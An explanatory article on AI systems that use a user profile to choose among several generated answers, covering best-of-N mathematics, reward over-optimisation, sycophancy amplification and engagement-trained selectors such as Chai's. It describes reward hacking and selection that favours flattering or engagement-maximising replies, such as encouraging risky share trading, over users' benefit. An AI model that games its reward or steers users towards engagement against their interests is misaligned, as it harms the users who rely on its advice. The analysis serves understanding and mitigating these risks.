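# Risks of AI systems that choose among candidate outputs using a user profile

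## What a profile-based selector is

A profile-based selector is a small machine-learning model that chooses which of several AI-written outputs a particular person sees. It works alongside a generator, usually a large language model like the ones behind ChatGPT. Language models choose words partly at random, so the same request can produce many different answers. Most chat systems generate and show just one, but a system with a selector generates several. It scores each for the user and shows the one with the highest score, normally without the user learning that the others existed.

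A profile-based selector combines two older technologies. Recommender systems, which rank videos or posts for each user, match existing items to people by predicted response. Reward models, which came out of chatbot training, learn from people's choices or ratings to predict how much people will like an output. A selector is in effect a reward model that also uses information about the user, or a recommender system whose items are generated when the user asks for them. *Language Ranker* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) develops the comparison with recommender systems in detail. It matches sampling answers from a language model to a recommender's retrieval stage, and choosing among those answers to its ranking stage.

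### From request to answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to quit their job to trade shares full time. Over many attempts at this question, the generator encourages the move in one answer out of eight. This is the base rate of encouragement, meaning its frequency before any selection. The other answers advise caution, for instance by suggesting a year of savings first or a trial with small sums.

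When the request arrives, the system looks up the user's profile, which is whatever information about the user the selector receives. The generator then samples N answers, here eight, which together form the candidate pool. For each candidate the selector takes in the request, the profile and the candidate's text, and returns a number. The system shows the candidate with the largest number. In symbols:

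`y* = argmax r_u(x, y), over all y in C`

Here x is the request, C is the candidate pool, and r_u(x, y) is the score of candidate y for user u. "Argmax" means the candidate with the highest score, and `y*` is the answer the user sees. Engineers call this procedure best-of-N.

In an invented example, two users type the same words, and the generator writes the same eight candidates for both. One user's profile records months of questions about options and borrowed money. For this user, the selector scores the encouraging answer 0.71 and the best of the cautious ones 0.64, so it chooses the encouraging answer. The other user's profile mentions a mortgage and two children, and the same two answers score 0.22 and 0.68. The formula contains no term for whether the advice is sound, so soundness counts only to the extent that training has made the score reflect it. A particular pool may also contain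 no encouraging answer, or three, and depending on what the selector favours, users may see encouragement far more or far less often than one time in eight.

How far can one pool split a population? Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, built a test that gives some idea. They collected eight answers, each from a different leading model of the time, to each of 10,402 open-ended prompts. They then simulated users as mixtures of ten existing reward models, so that the score user i gives an answer is a weighted sum:

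`R_i(x, y) = w_1·RM_1(x, y) + … + w_10·RM_10(x, y)`

The weights w differ from user to user. In populations of 1,000 simulated users, at least five of the eight answers were somebody's favourite on roughly 60% of test prompts, and the most popular answer was the favourite of a majority on only about half of the prompts. Each simulated user is a blend of scoring models, and the researchers chose both the answers and the blends to produce disagreement. Real people might differ less, or differ about other things. The result does show that a selector with eight competent answers to choose from can often give different users different answers.

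### What goes into a profile

Some profiles contain information the user has stated. For example, *Personalizing ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes custom instructions as a place for users to write what the chatbot should know about them and how they want it to respond. Other profiles record behaviour, such as ad clicks, past reviews or earlier conversations. A profile can also contain inferred traits, such as age or political leaning, which a model estimates from the user's behaviour or text.

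In practice these overlap, because systems condense raw records before using them. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has a language model infer a persona from several signals about a user, write a scoring rubric to fit that persona, and grade candidate answers against the rubric. The method also draws on the preferences of similar users, which improves accuracy when a user's own record is thin but means that strangers' tastes partly determine which answer the user gets.

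Profiles vary in form as well as content. A profile may be a paragraph of text, a set of weights as in *PersonalLLM*, membership of a cluster of similar users, or a long list of numbers that a neural network has computed from the user's history. A person can read and correct a paragraph of custom instructions, but not a list of several thousand numbers.

A scoring model has to be trained to use a profile. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test set for personalised scoring, reports that standard reward models score answers less accurately when a raw user profile is added to their input. Those models were trained on pairs of requests and answers, and the extra text disrupts their scoring.

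### A small selector in detail

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) give the most complete published account of a small selector in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*. They first asked whether an ordinary language model already produces well-personalised answers among its candidates. They used the evaluation metric to choose the best of N candidates, which gives an upper limit for any selector. The quality of the chosen answer kept rising up to 64 candidates. Four general-purpose reward models of about eight billion parameters, choosing from the same pools, captured at most 23% of the possible gain. On three question-answering datasets, they did no better than a single random sample.

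The design that Ma and colleagues propose leaves the reading to the generator. As a language model processes text, it represents what it has read so far in hidden states, which are lists of numbers, and the state at the end of a text works as a rough summary of it. Their generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has states of 3,584 numbers. The ranker takes three of these from the generator's final layer: h_x for the request, h_u for the profile and h_y for the candidate. It joins them into one list of 10,752 numbers and passes them through a multi-layer perceptron, a plain neural network of a few stacked layers, which puts out a single score:

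`r_u(x, y) = f(h_x, h_u, h_y)`

The request and profile states are the same for every candidate in the pool, so the system needs to compute them only once. It has no user-specific parameters, so a new user needs a profile but no training. The ranker comes in sizes from 1 million to 30 million parameters. The default is 2.8 million, about one three-thousandth the size of an eight-billion-parameter reward model. Ranker size made almost no difference to the results, presumably because the generator has already done the harder task of producing the candidates.

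For training, the generator wrote 64 candidates per request, and each was labeled with its ROUGE-L score against a reference text. ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1 and measures the length of the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The reference is text the user wrote, such as a journalist's headline for an article, a tweet or a product review. The question-answering benchmark has no reference answers, so the team used per-user answers released with *Personalized RewardBench*. The ranker then learned to predict which candidates in a pool would score high.

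The selector is therefore meant to choose text that resembles the user's own writing. This goal makes sense for a headline in a journalist's style, but is odd for advice about quitting a job, where the user presumably wants something other than their own words. Ma and colleagues leave a study with human readers to future work, so their results cannot show whether people prefer the selected texts.

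The ranker beat all four general reward models on all nine datasets, by 0.010 to 0.048 on ROUGE-L, the measure it was trained on. The gains can be small, as on news headlines, where the score rose from 0.144 for a single sample to 0.159 for the ranker's pick from 64. The ranker also won on BLEU, another overlap measure, which it was not trained on. An eight-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on the same data scored higher than the ranker on every dataset, but the 30-million-parameter ranker achieved between 45% and 94% of that model's gain.

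The main argument for the small model is speed. It scored 64 candidates in 0.098 milliseconds on one graphics processor, while the large reward models took about 2.4 seconds, more than 20,000 times as long. That figure assumes the small model can reuse hidden states from the generation step, which the team has not yet implemented. Their current code recomputes the states in a separate pass, which takes about 2.1 milliseconds per candidate and makes selection 18 times faster than with a large reward model. Part of that remaining gap is due to different serving software. Either way, selecting a candidate with the small model takes less time than generating the pool, which took 0.65 seconds for short texts and around 11 seconds for long answers.

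In the paper's appendix, Ma and colleagues report that giving the ranker another user's profile on the three review datasets changed the score of its picks by at most 0.0008 ROUGE-L. They explain that the generator also had the profile in its prompt, so every candidate already suited the user and the ranker only had to pick the closest. In this design, then, the profile affects the output mainly through the generator, even though the selector is called "profile-based". The share-trading example separates the two effects by giving the profile only to the selector, so the generator's base rate of 1 in 8 is the same for every user.

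The same ranker can also steer the generator word by word while it writes a single answer. On short texts and question answering, this helped about as much as choosing among two to four finished candidates. Because this method has no pool of candidates, it leaves no rejected answers to examine afterwards.

An even smaller selector, the ranker built by Zhang and colleagues, has under half a million parameters and trained on a programming dataset in about 70 seconds on an ordinary processor. They suggest giving each user a ranker that runs on the user's device and keeps learning from that user's behaviour. Their experiments cover mathematics, programming and function calls, where the same answer is correct for everyone, so the personal version remains a proposal.

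### Filters, routers, prompts and fine-tuning

Several other components shape what a user sees, and a product can combine all of them with a selector.

A safety filter removes outputs that break a rule, whoever the user is. It might pass all eight candidates or none, and it doesn't rank the ones it passes. *HLLM-Creator* (Chen, Ran and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter followed by a selection step in search advertising on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. A language model writes ad titles for groups of users with similar click histories. A rule-based filter called the Badcase Killer then removes titles with fabricated content, inappropriate numbers or sensitive terms. The remaining titles go into a library, and at each search request a selection module picks one title for each ad. An answer that encourages someone to trade shares for a living would probably pass this kind of filter,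 since it breaks no obvious rule, and the selector would then determine which users see it.

Routers act earlier, picking which model will handle a request before any answer exists. ChatGPT's Auto function, as The Decoder reported, switches from a fast model to a slower reasoning one when a question looks complex. Auto had by then become optional, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* now describes users choosing the model and the amount of thinking themselves. Routers can also be personalised. In *PersonalizedRouter*, Dai, Feng and You (2025) trained one that learns from a user's past interactions which of ten models to call, and tested it mostly on simulated users, with a small set of human data. Since a router acts before any answer is written, it can favour an encouraging answer about share trading only by picking a model that tends to encourage.

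Today's chatbots commonly put the profile in the prompt. If a ChatGPT user turns on the chat history setting, the chatbot draws on past conversations to personalise its replies. The profile then changes what the generator is likely to write. The share of encouraging answers might rise from 1 in 8 to 1 in 4 for one user and fall to 1 in 20 for another, although the system never chooses among finished answers.

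Fine-tuning changes the generator's parameters, in principle separately for each user. Zollo and colleagues consider this impractical at scale because no user supplies enough data and the operator would have to store a separate copy of the model, or at least a set of add-on weights, for each user. A selector avoids the problem because all users share one generator.

For anyone testing such a system, the important difference is that prompting and fine-tuning change the generator's base rate, while a selector does not. Testing a prompted or fine-tuned generator under the same conditions will therefore detect the change. With a selector, a tester who samples the generator alone will still find encouragement in one answer out of eight, regardless of what users see.

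### Cases near the boundary

Among commercial uses, advertising comes closest to the full design. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offers advertisers a tool that creates several variations of an ad and shows each account a version "based on what they're most likely to respond to", according to Meta's *Advantage+ Creative* page. This fits the definition of a selector because the tool generates variants, predicts what each viewer will respond to, and shows them one version. Meta does not describe the predictive model on that page or say how much of the variation comes from generative AI.

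Unlike a chatbot's pool, this one has the advantage that a human can look at it beforehand. A chatbot writes its candidates after the user has asked, when nobody has time to read them all. In Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*, an advertiser who opts in to AI-written text gets alternative wordings (the sample response lists five for a television ad). An ad created the usual way stays paused until the advertiser switches it on.

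The Douyin system is a slightly less certain match. Its model writes titles for particular user groups, 256 of them in the live test, and where the selection module chose a personalised title, clicks rose 1.789% compared with the best ordinary title. But Chen and colleagues do not report which facts about the user, if any, the module uses to choose a title, so the selection itself may not be personalised.

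A second Meta system falls outside the definition because it uses no user profile. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) used a one-billion-parameter ranker, trained on past advertising experiments, to score AI-written ad variants. Humans reviewed the shortlist before a live experiment to find one winner per campaign, the same for every viewer. The study is still relevant to selectors because it compared the ranker's scores with what people did. In the main test of 50 ads, the ranker's top choice finished 43rd, but its top 30 contained five of the six ads that beat the best human-written one. The scores were therefore informative about the pool, even though the highest score was badly wrong. A selector that shows its top-scoring candidate relies on the highest score being right. This evidence is limited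 because the study reports only one ranker and clicks on ads are noisy.

Dewu, a Chinese shopping and community app, has a search component that also closely resembles a selector, but its candidates are not outputs in the sense that matters here. The app rewrites users' search queries in several ways to find more relevant posts. *SPEAR* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the component, which weighs these rewrites using information about the user and is trained on clicks. It blends the rewrites instead of showing one, and the user sees only the search results.

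ChatGPT's age prediction uses an inferred trait to change the chatbot's behaviour across a whole account, but OpenAI describes no step that samples several answers and chooses among them. OpenAI announced the feature in January 2026 in *Our approach to age prediction*. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system looks at signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use the chatbot and the age of the account. If it estimates that the user may be under 18, the account moves to a separate version, which OpenAI presented that August in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. That version places more restrictions on violence and on sexual or romantic roleplay, and it steers homework questions towards step-by-step help. If the system misjudges an adult, they can verify their age to get the ordinary version back. A company that built a selector could use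 the same estimate as one input.

### What is in use and what is research

| System | What it chooses among | Does a user profile affect the choice? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage+ Creative (Meta) | Variations of an ad | Yes, for each account | Commercial product |
| Douyin search ads (Chen and colleagues) | AI-written ad titles | Titles target user groups; inputs to the final choice not reported | Deployed |
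| Meta ad testing (Lee and colleagues) | AI-written and human-written ads | No | Deployed |
| Dewu search (Wu and colleagues) | Query rewrites that users never see | Yes | Deployed since 2025 |
| ChatGPT age prediction (OpenAI) | Account versions, with no candidate answers | Yes, through inferred age | Deployed |
| Small ranker (Ma and colleagues) | Up to 64 sampled texts | Yes, though mostly through the prompt | Research |
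| Language Ranker (Zhang and colleagues) | Sampled solutions to set tasks | No; a per-user version is only a proposal | Research |
| *P-GenRM* (Zhang and colleagues) | Candidate answers | Yes | Research |
| PersonalizedRouter (Dai and colleagues) | Models, before any answer exists | Yes | Research |

The documented deployments are thus in advertising and search, where the candidates are short and success is measured in clicks. For general-purpose chatbots, OpenAI's public pages on memory, age prediction and model choice describe no mechanism that samples several answers and picks one by user profile. This is weak evidence that no company does so, because companies do not publish everything about how their products work. The closest known case in conversation is the companion app Chai, which has chosen among sampled replies by predicting engagement from the conversation so far.

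## What choosing the top-scoring candidate does to the output

Selection pressure is how strongly choosing by score changes what a user sees, compared with showing one of the generator's answers at random. In best-of-N, it depends on N, the number of candidates. When N is 1, there is no choice to make, so the user in the share-trading example gets encouragement at the base rate of one time in eight. As N grows, the top-scoring candidate tends to have a higher score, so the user more often sees the kinds of answer that tend to score well.

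### The best-of-N identity

An exact formula for the change comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a chatbot on people's ratings.) For a single request x:

`rate after best-of-N − base rate = N · Cov( g(x, y), U_x(y)^(N−1) )`

Here y is an answer from the generator, and g(x, y) is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour of interest (in the example, encouragement to trade) and 0 if it does not. U_x(y) is the answer's score quantile, the share of the generator's answers to the same request that score no higher. Raising the quantile to the power N−1 gives the chance that the answer scores at least as high as all N−1 other candidates in its pool. Cov is the covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages, taken over the generator's answers before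 selection. It is positive when answers that show the behaviour are more likely than others to get the top score.

A candidate wins if the other N−1 candidates all score lower, which has probability U^(N−1). Any of the N candidates may be the winner, so the rate of encouragement after selection is N times the average of g · U^(N−1). The average of U^(N−1) is 1/N, because exactly one candidate in each pool wins. The base rate, which is the average of g, therefore equals N times the product of the averages of g and U^(N−1). Subtracting this from the rate after selection leaves N times the covariance of g and U^(N−1).

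Shapira and colleagues assume that two candidates never tie for the top score. If a selector gives coarse scores, such as one to five stars, ties are common, and the result also depends on how the system breaks them.

Only the order of the scores matters in this formula. The selector chooses an encouraging answer whether it leads by 0.71 to 0.64 or by 0.9 to 0.1. The formula also applies to each user separately, since a selector with a fixed profile is one way of scoring answers. The covariance differs between users, while the generator's base rate stays the same.

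### The ceiling in the share-trading example

If the first user's selector always scores encouraging answers above cautious ones, the covariance with eight candidates is about 0.066. Multiplying by 8 gives 0.53, and adding the base rate of 0.125 gives 0.656, so this user sees an encouraging answer about 66% of the time.

There is a shorter route to the same number. The selector can show encouragement only if the pool contains at least one encouraging answer. Each candidate lacks it with probability 7/8, so all eight lack it with probability (7/8)^8, or 34%, and the remaining 66% is the ceiling. For any output with base rate p:

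`highest possible rate = 1 − (1 − p)^N`

The second user's selector always scores candidates with encouragement lowest. The covariance is about −0.0156, and multiplying it by eight cancels the base rate almost exactly. This user sees encouragement only if all eight candidates contain it, about once in 17 million requests.

Most selectors will have a weaker preference than either of these. If encouraging answers are spread evenly over the top half of the scores, best-of-8 shows an encouraging answer 25% of the time. Adding more candidates barely changes that rate, because encouraging answers make up only a quarter of the highest-scoring answers.

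A behaviour's average score may not show whether selection will make it more common. For example, if a quarter of encouraging answers score above all other answers and the rest score below them, choosing the better of two candidates cuts the rate of encouragement from 12.5% to 7%. Choosing the best of eight raises it from 12.5% to 22%, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one of the few very high scorers. A test with small pools can therefore get the direction of the effect wrong for a product that uses large ones. Shapira and colleagues describe the same reversal in training, where a few answers with extremely high scores can outweigh a low average.

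They also tested whether the direction of the change is predictable in practice, using questions in which the user states a mistaken belief. On questions where the reward model gave higher average scores to agreeing with the user than to correcting them, increasing N made agreement more common. On the remaining questions, it made agreement less common.

### Rare outputs

The table gives the highest rate at which a selector could show a behaviour. For an output that the generator produces once in 1,000 answers, this ceiling is about 1% with 10 candidates and 6.2% with 64. When outputs are this rare, the ceiling is close to N times the base rate, where N is the number of candidates. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the related fact that best-of-N never makes any single output more than N times as likely.

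| Base rate | N = 8 | N = 10 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 65.6% | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 9.6% | 47.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 6.2% |

These figures are reached only if the selector scores candidates showing the behaviour above all others. This could happen even when such outputs are rare, because the selector has seen few of them in training and its scores for them are the least reliable.

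The ceiling assumes that the generator writes each candidate independently. Some systems may instead ask the generator for varied answers. If every pool of eight contained exactly one encouraging answer, the base rate would still be 1 in 8, but a selector could show the user an encouraging answer every time.

### Over-optimisation

A selector's score estimates how much the user would value an answer. Choosing from more candidates raises the winner's expected score, but beyond some point its actual quality can fall. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value and pays too much. Similarly, the selector has often overrated the top-scoring answer in a large pool.

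The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the team let a reward model with six billion parameters stand in for people. It compared answers in 100,000 pairs, and the team used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The small models then picked winners from pools of answers, and the large model graded those winners. As N grew, the grades first rose and then fell, following the curve:

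`R = d · (α − β·d), where d = √KL and KL = log N − (N − 1)/N`

R is the gain in real quality over an unselected answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far selection has moved the distribution of answers from the generator's own. KL grows slowly with N, from 1.2 at N = 8 to 3.2 at N = 64 and about 10 at N = 60,000. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, and beyond it the formula predicts answers worse than an unselected one. Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results from pools of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with pools of up to 60,000.

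Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, while models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A generator with six billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but quality peaked at almost the same KL for both, so using a better generator did not mean the reward model could be optimized against any further before quality fell. Selectors can be as small as the smallest models in this study. However, a ranker like that of Ma and colleagues uses a larger model's hidden states, so its own parameter count is a poor guide to its accuracy.

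For quality to fall, the score's errors must be worse among the highest-scoring answers. Simple random error would only make quality rise more slowly than the score. If the score is real quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any gain in score is real. Gao and colleagues think the errors are worse among high-scoring answers mainly because strong selection picks answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model will keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

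### How many candidates are too many

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived a limit on how far the selected answer can fall short of a high-quality comparison. One part of the limit shrinks roughly as 1/N, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The other part grows as √N · ε, where ε is the selector's typical error on the generator's ordinary answers. It grows because selection can make misjudged answers up to N times as common, which multiplies the average squared error by up to N and the typical error by up to √N. With 64 candidates, a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 could become 0.4.

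This is a worst case, but Huang and colleagues constructed examples in which the loss grows that fast. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased. They add that an operator may be unable to tell where the decline begins, especially for an individual request.

Huang and colleagues' theory also implies that best-of-N is an inferior method even with the ideal N. Sriraman and Block dispute this because they measure success by win rate, which is how often the selected answer beats a fresh one from the generator. By that measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method can be, up to a small factor. But a win rate counts slightly worse advice and ruinous advice equally as losses, so the average quality that Huang and colleagues use is the better guide where a few bad answers could do serious harm. On either measure,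 too large an N can make results worse.

The safe amount of selection also depends on training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the best achievable gain in quality grows roughly as:

`√( min{ log M, K } )`

Once the permitted KL divergence passes roughly log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, more selection brings no further real gain and risks over-optimisation. In a larger version of the 2022 experiment, with a 70-billion-parameter judge, up to 300,000 comparisons and pools of up to 8,192 answers, peak quality closely followed the square root of log M. Gains therefore grow very slowly with data. In the theory, doubling the gain that 100 comparisons allow would take 100 million comparisons.

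A single user is unlikely to supply thousands of comparisons, so a personal selector must learn mostly from other people. The experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues used one judge to represent everyone, so they could not measure how soon over-optimisation begins for a user with unusual tastes.

Khalaf and colleagues list three patterns besides a rise and then a fall: quality can improve steadily as N grows, worsen from the start, or dip before recovering. The curve can also turn more than once. Suppose answers are good if their scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Average quality then rises up to N = 3, falls until about N = 45, and rises again. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the curve never turns more than once, which would make the best N easy to find, but this example shows that the theorem does not hold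 for every relation between score and quality.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to use a moderate N. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm finds the N with the best average quality, but it needs a sample of answers whose true quality is known. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) provides a warning sign that uses only the scores. It models best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. The theory covers only problems with checkable answers, which excludes most personal advice.

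Other methods change the selection rule. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random but gives higher scorers a better chance. A single setting adjusts it between a purely random choice and ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues simulated a score that was wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With pools of about 50 or more candidates, a well-tuned soft rule improved average quality by around 10% over always taking the top scorer.

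Huang and colleagues instead use pessimism, distrusting high scores for answers the generator rarely gives. Their rule gives each candidate a chance of being chosen proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, which limits how common any one answer can become. The quality it guarantees does not fall as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the same principle and reports that accuracy on GSM8K keeps improving with N, while accuracy under ordinary best-of-N rises and then falls.

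Sriraman and Block propose the simplest rule of this kind, in which the system picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of the pool. If that fraction is one eighth, selection makes no output more than eight times as likely, however large the pool. With 64 candidates, a favoured output with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 is then chosen 0.8% of the time, compared with 6.2% if the system always picks the top scorer.

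Picking at random from the best eight of 64 candidates does much less to limit common behaviours than rare ones. If each candidate has a 1 in 8 chance of being encouraging and the selector always favours encouragement, the chosen answer is still encouraging 87% of the time. The remedies mainly protect against scores that are wrong about unusual answers, so a selector that consistently prefers a common kind of bad advice needs a different score.

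### Whether a selector only picks what the generator would have said anyway

One could argue that selectors add no risk of their own, because they write no text and any answer they pick could have come from the generator alone.

Choosing the top-scoring of N candidates cannot yield an output that the generator never produces, however large N is. The well-suited answers in Ma and colleagues' tests were already in the pool. Selection can also make a product safer, since a selector that reliably ranks harmful answers last will show one only when every candidate is harmful. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-N. Choosing among candidates is therefore harmless in itself, and the danger comes from what the score rewards and where it is wrong.

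But the argument treats all of the generator's possible outputs as equally likely. In the share-trading example, the first user sees encouragement five times as often as the generator produces it, and the second user almost never sees it. An average over many users might still look unremarkable.

The argument is weaker still for a conversation, because the selector acts on every reply. Suppose the first user asks five questions about trading, and each candidate answer has a 1 in 8 chance of encouraging it. Without selection, all five answers encourage trading in only about one conversation in 33,000, even though the generator could easily have written any one of them. A selector that chooses among eight candidates and always favours encouragement raises this to about one conversation in eight. These figures treat the replies as independent, whereas in a real conversation each answer affects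 the next.

Selection also weakens what a safety test of the generator can guarantee. Suppose an operator accepts a harmful output in one of every 1,000 answers users receive. If a selector picks each answer from 64 candidates, the generator would have to produce that output in only about one of every 64,000 candidates to guarantee the same rate regardless of how the selector chooses.

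## What the selector is trained to predict

Selection makes some answers more common than others, depending on what the selector has learned to score highly. Four possible targets are easy to confuse: the answer a user would pick, the answer that keeps the user engaged, the answer the user would endorse on reflection, and the answer that benefits the user. Engagement means measured use, such as replies, conversation length or return visits. In the share-trading example, the selector could choose a different candidate for each target.

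| Target | What a developer could record | Answer it might favour |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Votes between two answers, ratings | The encouraging one, if it is more pleasant to read |
| Engagement | Replies, time spent, return visits | One that offers to pick the first shares together |
| Endorsement on reflection | Surveys, regrets, written instructions | A critical one, if the user has asked for frank advice about money |
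| Benefit | The user's finances a year later | Whichever leaves the user better off |

The targets often agree, at least in part. Someone who asks when a pharmacy closes will pick the answer with the correct time, endorse it later and benefit from it. But that answer also ends the conversation, so a selector trained to predict whether users reply would score it lower.

Developers mostly train on choices and engagement because products record them automatically and in large amounts. Surveys yield far less data. Benefit to the user is even harder to record. For example, a trader's losses may come a year later, and no log connects them to one answer. Other targets are possible. Ma and colleagues' small ranker favors outputs that resemble the user's own writing, and an advertiser might want a selector that changes people's minds.

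### Inconsistent preferences

Companies earn money from attention, which is one explanation for the gap between engagement and benefit. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that the gap can arise even when a platform only wants to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably be right to conclude that the guest wanted more.

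In their model, each user has an impulsive side, called system 1, and a side that thinks ahead, called system 2. The user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next without thinking. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to visit the platform in the first place. The average value and length of a visit are then:

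`value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p·W/(1 − p)`

`length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)`

Here v is the average value of an item while system 2 is still interested, and W is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the same time. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. An item triggers system 1 with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit the user wants, and the second covers the items they consume after they would rather have left.

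Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8. With no moreishness (p = 0), a visit lasts five items and is worth 10. If p rises to 0.9, the visit lasts 14 items but is worth only 1. At p = 10/11 it lasts 15 items and is worth nothing, and with any further increase the user stops visiting. As p rises, the platform sees engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. If the platform instead kept p at zero and raised q to 14/15 by making its content interesting for longer, visits would also last 15 items but each would be worth 30, so session length alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

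Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content differs from the most valuable content, the engaging content either is more moreish or holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. Their example of the latter is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot could do the same by explaining only the first step, so that the user has to ask again. Engagement is a good guide when nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

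The model shows that a selector trained on engagement can fail its users, but not how often this happens. It assumes that items are independent and that users can judge before a visit how worthwhile it will be, and neither assumption fits a conversation well. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, so their model distinguishes what people engage with from what they endorse, but not from what benefits them. For example, a person can decide after long thought to trade shares for a living and still lose everything.

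### The Chai experiment

In 2023 the companion app Chai, whose chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters, used its own users to test selectors trained on engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a generator with six billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels because ordinary conversation data had made it bland. The generator wrote four candidate replies to each message, and a selector picked one. The smallest of the main selectors, a version of the early language model GPT-2, had 124 million parameters. Its only input was the recent conversation, so it had no user profile.

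Most of the training labels came from the app's logs. Under one label, a reply was good if the user then sent at least one or two more messages, depending on the version. Under another, a reply was bad if the user pressed the button to generate another.

Irvine and colleagues then randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without a selector. In tests lasting about twelve hours, conversations grew longer as the selector's training data increased, and were about 50% longer with 24 million examples. Ten times more data added about 11 percentage points, while a selector ten times larger added only 5. Choosing from 16 candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%.

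The paper's abstract gives 70% as the largest increase in conversation length, but the highest figure in its results for adding a selector with four candidates is 51%. Combining that with the gain from 16 candidates would give about 71%, which may be the source of the abstract's figure. The paper still has placeholders for some results, so its exact figures may be unreliable.

A longer test followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days. It compared three selectors of 124 million parameters with no selector at all:

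| The selector predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in every 100 new users would have been active on day 30 without a selector, an increase of 30.3% means that 13 were.

The selector that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, so these two measures of engagement are different targets. Not asking for a new reply is closer to a measure of choice, because the user has accepted the reply. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, system 2 decides whether to come back, so retention would be better evidence than conversation length that users valued the replies. But people may also return out of habit or dependence, and the model doesn't include how past use can make a person want more.

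Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, requests for new replies and retention. They did not measure whether users felt better or worse after a month, whether users were glad they had spent the time, or whether the replies were accurate or harmful. The app collected star ratings, but the team used them only to train further selectors and did not report whether ratings improved. The experiment shows that a very small selector can change how thousands of people behave, but not whether the change was good for them.

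Meta has since used similar predictions to help train the generator itself, which Chai's selector leaves unchanged. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved its character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Small models predicted whether a user would continue within ten minutes or give a thumbs up, and Meta used these predictions to help choose training examples. Meta relied mainly on trained annotators, because user behaviour was too noisy a signal. Seven of the eight chatbots released between July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement in week-long tests, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. These gains reflect the whole process, not just the behavioural predictions.

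### What people pick

Arena is a website where people type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses 115,396 of these votes to estimate what people value in an answer and how much their tastes differ. The estimates cover accuracy (scored from 0 to 10 by a language model), thirteen style features such as length and emoji, and which model wrote the answer.

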